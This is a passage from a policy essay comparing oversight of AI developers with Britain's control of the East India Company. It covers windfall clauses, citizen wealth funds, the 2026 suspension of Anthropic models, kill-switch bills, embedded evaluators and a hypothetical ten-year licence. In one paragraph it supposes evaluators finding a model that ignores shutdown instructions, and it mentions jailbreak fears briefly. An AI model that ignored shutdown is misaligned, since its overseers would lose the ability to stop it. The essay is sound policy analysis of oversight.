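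*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) suggests a way to share a company's profits with people who cannot invest in it. The company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example more than 1 percent of the world's output. The promise has a low expected cost while such profits are unlikely. But a company that earned them would have a strong motive to escape the promise, and might by then be powerful enough to succeed.

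### Paying dividends to citizens

A national wealth fund invests on behalf of a whole population, so people don't need savings of their own to benefit. Alaska's fund, built on oil revenue, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, including $1,000 each in 2025. Altman proposed something similar for AI in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and every adult citizen would receive a payment. If nobody sold the shares, the public would own more than a fifth of each company after ten years.

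In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left the government and the companies to work out where the initial money would come from, which is the hardest part. Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion, five times Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter rate. To cover this by paying out 4 percent of its value each year, the fund would need $8.5 trillion.

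Foreigners would get nothing from such a fund unless their own governments set one up, even though they make up most of OpenAI's users and some may lose work to its products. The fund would therefore treat people differently by nationality, which share ownership hardly does today.

A fund that pays citizens dividends from AI companies could also weaken their protection from those companies. If voters depend on the dividends, their government loses popularity whenever it restrains the companies. France had a similar problem in 1720, when the king was the largest shareholder in Law's company. Spreading the fund's money across many industries, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce the conflict, because the dividend would depend less on any one developer. That would help less if a few developers came to earn most of the economy's profits.

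## Licences, inspections and shutdown powers over AI developers

Dividends would give Americans a share of AI developers' profits but no way to stop a developer that harmed them. They would need a government with powers like those Britain used on its chartered companies. The US government already has some such powers, and in June 2026 it used one to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from everyone, including Americans.

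### Corporations without an expiry date

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's main business. Delaware will register almost any lawful company within a day for a small fee, without assessing whether it will benefit the public. The company lasts indefinitely unless its founders set an end date. Parliament had to decide in 1813 and 1833 whether to renew the East India Company's privileges, but no AI developer faces a similar renewal date.

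Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers. States rarely do this to a large, solvent business. In one of the best-known attempts, New York's highest court dissolved a sugar refiner in 1890 because it had joined a national cartel, the Sugar Trust. The trust reorganised as a New Jersey corporation and by 1892 controlled about 98 percent of American sugar refining. Courts are also reluctant to order dissolution. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the state's attorney general dissolve the National Rifle Association over its executives' alleged misuse of money, because milder remedies were available. Even if a court dissolved an AI developer, another company could buy its models, chips and contracts and continue its work.

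State officials had more leverage over OpenAI, because it began as a charity and attorneys general supervise what happens to charities' property. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions that included these:

- The non-profit OpenAI Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
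- The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI stays in California and gives the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

A committee can halt a release, which is a real limit, but its members are OpenAI's own directors, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general can enforce the conditions, but the conditions have no renewal date when they could ask for better ones. They never had the chance to set such conditions for Anthropic, which was a business from the start. Both companies are public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If one fails to do so, Delaware law lets only shareholders with a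 large enough stake sue, which excludes customers and neighbours.

### A licence that nobody has published

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Developers may volunteer to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Like most executive orders, it also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital could not use it to sue to become a trusted partner.

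Technology leaders had already helped to weaken the order. Lawfare reports that officials cancelled a signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, and others in the industry. When Trump signed the order twelve days later, the period of government access had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and in July the administration approved a wider release. Officials reportedly finished the framework for future models in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*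 that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request. Just Security noted that the administration could lawfully require permits only under an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and expected the courts to block any attempt to do so without one. But a lawsuit can take months, and by the time a developer won, competitors might have overtaken its model. The developer would also risk the treatment that Anthropic had just received. Conner is therefore right about the effect of the framework, although "licence" is a loose term for it because its terms were not published, whereas Thomas Sandys's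 lawyers could read the East India Company's charter and challenge it in court.

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised, unwritten controls worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed.

### How Americans lost Fable 5

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic switched both models off for every customer "to ensure compliance", presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality that evening.

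*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again early, in the last week of June, while DW describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Fable, the version for the general public, came back for everyone on 1 July, so a subscriber in Ohio was without it for as long as one in Berlin. The harm was limited because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working.

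The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same software flaws without that technique. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government did not explain its concern in any detail in its letter, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

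The US Commerce Department withdrew the controls in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to give federal agencies its frontier models before release and to set up teams of its own staff to keep the models in line with government priorities. The Trump administration used the threat of revocation to get this early access, much as English kings had used it to get loans from the East India Company. Early access may make Americans safer, but they cannot check how officials use it.

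The order was a fast way to revoke permission. The Commerce Department needed only one letter, whereas William III would have had to give the East India Company three years' notice. The country could manage without Fable for nineteen days, but the same letter would do far more damage if hospitals were using the model to order drugs.

### Other powers the government could use

LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, ranked the existing laws that could help the government to oversee advanced AI models. It put these at the top:

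- **The Defense Production Act** lets the president demand information from companies and put government orders ahead of private ones.
- **Export controls** can cover software and data as well as goods. Showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export.
- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency.
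- **Funding conditions** let agencies attach rules to federal money.
- **Consumer protection law** lets the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

The weaker candidates include antitrust law, reviews of foreign investment and a 1934 law on communications in wartime. LawAI concluded that all of them together would not create a full licensing system. It wrote this before anyone had used export controls to withdraw a model. The most drastic option would be to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, but presidents have not used their power to allocate materials since the Cold War, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

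Officials decide whether to use these powers. Someone who loses a job or a medical appointment because of an AI system can complain to the Federal Trade Commission but cannot force the agency to act.

Export controls also generally do not apply to software that a developer has already published. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. The government could not then recall a dangerous model. People could also fall back on a published model if the government or the developer switched off a better one, so publishing weights weakens both the state's power over the model and the company's power over its customers.

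Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed a more direct power in July 2026. Their AI Kill Switch Act, described in Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a catastrophe, and a company that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it could pay the maximum fine with little more than a tenth of its revenue. The fine alone would not make a determined company obey, so the government would also need a way to cut off the company's electricity or cloud computing.

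### Services that the government cannot replace

A government can credibly threaten to shut down a model only if people can do without it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this problem for businesses that depend on the models, and the problem applies equally to the government.

The US government already has a supplier of this kind in another industry. In *Outsourcing the final frontier*, Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) compare Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX with the East India companies. They calculate that SpaceX launched 94 percent of American mass sent to orbit in 2025, even though NASA had tried to preserve competition. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump threatened to cancel his government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying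 crews to the International Space Station. He took this back within hours, and the government kept using SpaceX.

Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that governments are lenient with a national champion when they are competing with another country, because restraining it might put them behind. Meanwhile, the company becomes harder to replace, so reform tends to come only after a crisis. Britain's treatment of the East India Company during its wars with France fits this pattern well. It is less certain that AI resembles the space industry, because customers can switch chatbots much more easily than a space agency can switch rockets, and several American companies make competitive models.

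But government policy is increasing the dependence. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The Pentagon had other suppliers when it blacklisted Anthropic, but switching would be much harder if it had built its planning, logistics and intelligence work around a single model.

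If the government took over a developer's service, it could seize the model and the chips fairly quickly, but not the staff. Britain kept the East India Company's officials in 1858, whereas some AI engineers would probably resign and work for a competitor.

### Inspectors who work inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

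The closest historical parallel is the Board of Control, the ministers who supervised the East India Company from 1784.

| | Board of Control | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Act of Parliament | Company's invitation | Agreement with the company |
| What they could see | Company papers on government, war and revenue | Much of what employees see | Material within an agreed scope |
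| Power over decisions | Could rewrite orders to India | None | None |
| Company's control over reports | None | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Who learns the findings | Ministers, and Parliament if they choose | The public | The public |

The Board worked partly through secret orders, whereas the evaluators can publish what they find. Publication is valuable because developers otherwise write their own reports. Amodei accepted in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

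The redactions and delays matter most when a finding is urgent or embarrassing. Suppose evaluators discover that a model ignores shutdown instructions, and the company asks them to wait 60 days before disclosing this while it fixes the fault. The delay might keep criminals from exploiting the fault, but customers would unknowingly go on using a dangerous product. An independent judge could decide such cases better than the company can.

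Evaluators also cannot make anyone act. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for agencies that can fine a bank or close it. Even regulators with those powers do not always press banks hard enough to fix serious problems. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

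### Subpoenas and campaign money

A committee of the US Congress can demand papers from an AI developer and question its executives on oath, which House of Commons committees normally could not do to the East India Company's directors. Someone who defies such a demand, called a subpoena, can go to prison for up to a year. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so a company might refuse without being punished if the administration supported it.

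Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. One obvious subject is the unpublished framework, which several senators had already asked about by letter. The administration could resist. After a House committee subpoenaed Trump's accountants in April 2019, his lawsuits delayed the papers for about three and a half years, until September 2022.

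Members of Congress also have to think about campaign money. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, less than three hours of sales at its third-quarter rate, to an opposing group, Public First Action.

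*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, judged that AI decided few votes and that the industry's groups did poorly in November while pro-safety groups did well. Money evidently does not guarantee influence, and the developers' disagreements gave voters some protection. The East India Company's supporters in the Commons were also divided between the parties, but no rival companies paid for opposing campaigns. If one AI developer bought or outgrew the others, it could spend money against anyone who wanted to investigate it without another developer funding the other side.

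### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

At the end of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law on the most advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace for the whole frontier. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and letting the government block training or releases. Anthropic had already asked in June for the government to have this blocking power, provided that a statute made the process transparent and fair.

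David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which drew attention to calls for reform, was "orchestrated".

The charge is worth taking seriously, because the East India Company also defended its monopoly as a public service. If audits cost $10 million a year, they would take about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter rate, but 20 percent of a start-up's if it sold $50 million a year. A revenue threshold like the one in the Kill Switch Act would exempt the start-up. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, since it would slow whichever company was about to build on the strongest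 model and give the others time to catch up. But it might help the leaders if it applied equally to competitors several months behind, because those competitors could then never close the gap.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so he thinks it would need an international agreement. If he is right, Congress would face the temptation that Marcuzzi and Terzi describe, to relax the limits on its own companies each time a foreign rival got closer.

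### A government that gains the company's power

President Milei of Argentina blames states for the abuses of chartered companies, and a licensing system for AI developers could prove him partly right. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a president who can withhold approval can block a developer's revenue and demand concessions in return for approval. The president might first demand a safety test that most people would welcome, and later make demands about the model's answers to voters' questions about the president.

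American television shows how this can work. Stations need federal licences, and in September 2025 Brendan Carr, the head of the agency that issues them, threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day, although the agency had not revoked any licence or opened a formal case. The network brought the show back within a week after a public outcry.

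An AI model answers far more questions than a comedian, and each user sees only their own answers, so pressure on its developer could be much harder to notice. Conner imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to new models while keeping the Democrats out. He has no evidence that this has happened, and he writes for an organisation close to the Democrats. But in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026), Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute has a similar worry, that officials could turn oversight against companies they dislike.

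Courts could limit the danger. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to decide quickly and justify any ban before a judge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing system for model weights should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Under rules like those in *Freedman*, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence about Fable soon after 12 June, though it could have presented the sensitive parts in private.

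### A ten-year licence

Suppose that Congress gave a developer a licence from the start of 2028 to the end of 2037, and that by the end the company had annual sales of $200 billion, 60 percent of them in the United States. The licence has these conditions:

- The company gets no monopoly, and pays a fixed fee that Congress cannot raise in return for renewal.
- Public inspectors work inside the company and publish their findings, and only a judge can approve redactions.
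- Every hospital, bank and public office that uses the model must be able to switch suppliers within 30 days, and the company must prove this in a yearly test.
- Anyone whom the company harms by breaking the licence can sue to enforce it.
- Congress must begin a public review three years before the licence ends.

*Dependence* would hold, because without renewal the company would lose $120 billion a year, and moving abroad would not recover its American sales. But the threat of non-renewal might be too severe to use for ordinary faults, so the law would also need smaller penalties, such as a ban on signing new customers. The company would have little reason to build American data centres in 2036 if it was unsure of renewal. An early decision would reduce this problem, which also worried William III.

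The inspectors and the review would improve the state's knowledge, though perhaps nobody would fully understand the model. Ten years is also a long time in this industry. If OpenAI had received such a licence when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the licence would still have six years to run. Congress would have written the conditions before it knew about AI agents that could break into other companies' computers. Congress would do better to let a regulator revise the safety conditions every year and keep the ten-year term only for the right to operate.

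*Independence* would be in doubt from the start. The company could spend $1 billion on an election, which is half of 1 percent of its sales. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent roughly $16 billion on the whole 2024 federal election. Congress could ban licence holders from giving money to campaign groups, but the Supreme Court has protected companies' independent political spending since 2010 and might strike the ban down. Regulators can also come to renew licences out of habit. American television licences last eight years, and regulators almost always renew them.

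The fixed fee would help with *answerability*, because Congress could not sell a renewal as Parliament repeatedly did. The right to sue would let citizens enforce the conditions even if the president wanted to favour the company. Neither would stop a president from privately asking the company to change the model's answers, so the inspectors would have to publish such requests too.

*Capacity* would depend more on the market in 2037 than on the licence. If four developers each served a quarter of the country's hospitals, Congress could refuse to renew one licence. The other three would each need a third more computing power, some of which they could rent from the closing company. If one developer served 80 percent, its competitors would need five times their computing power within 30 days. The yearly tests might show that each hospital could switch on its own, but not that all of them could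 switch at once. Congress would then almost certainly renew the licence, whatever the inspectors had found.
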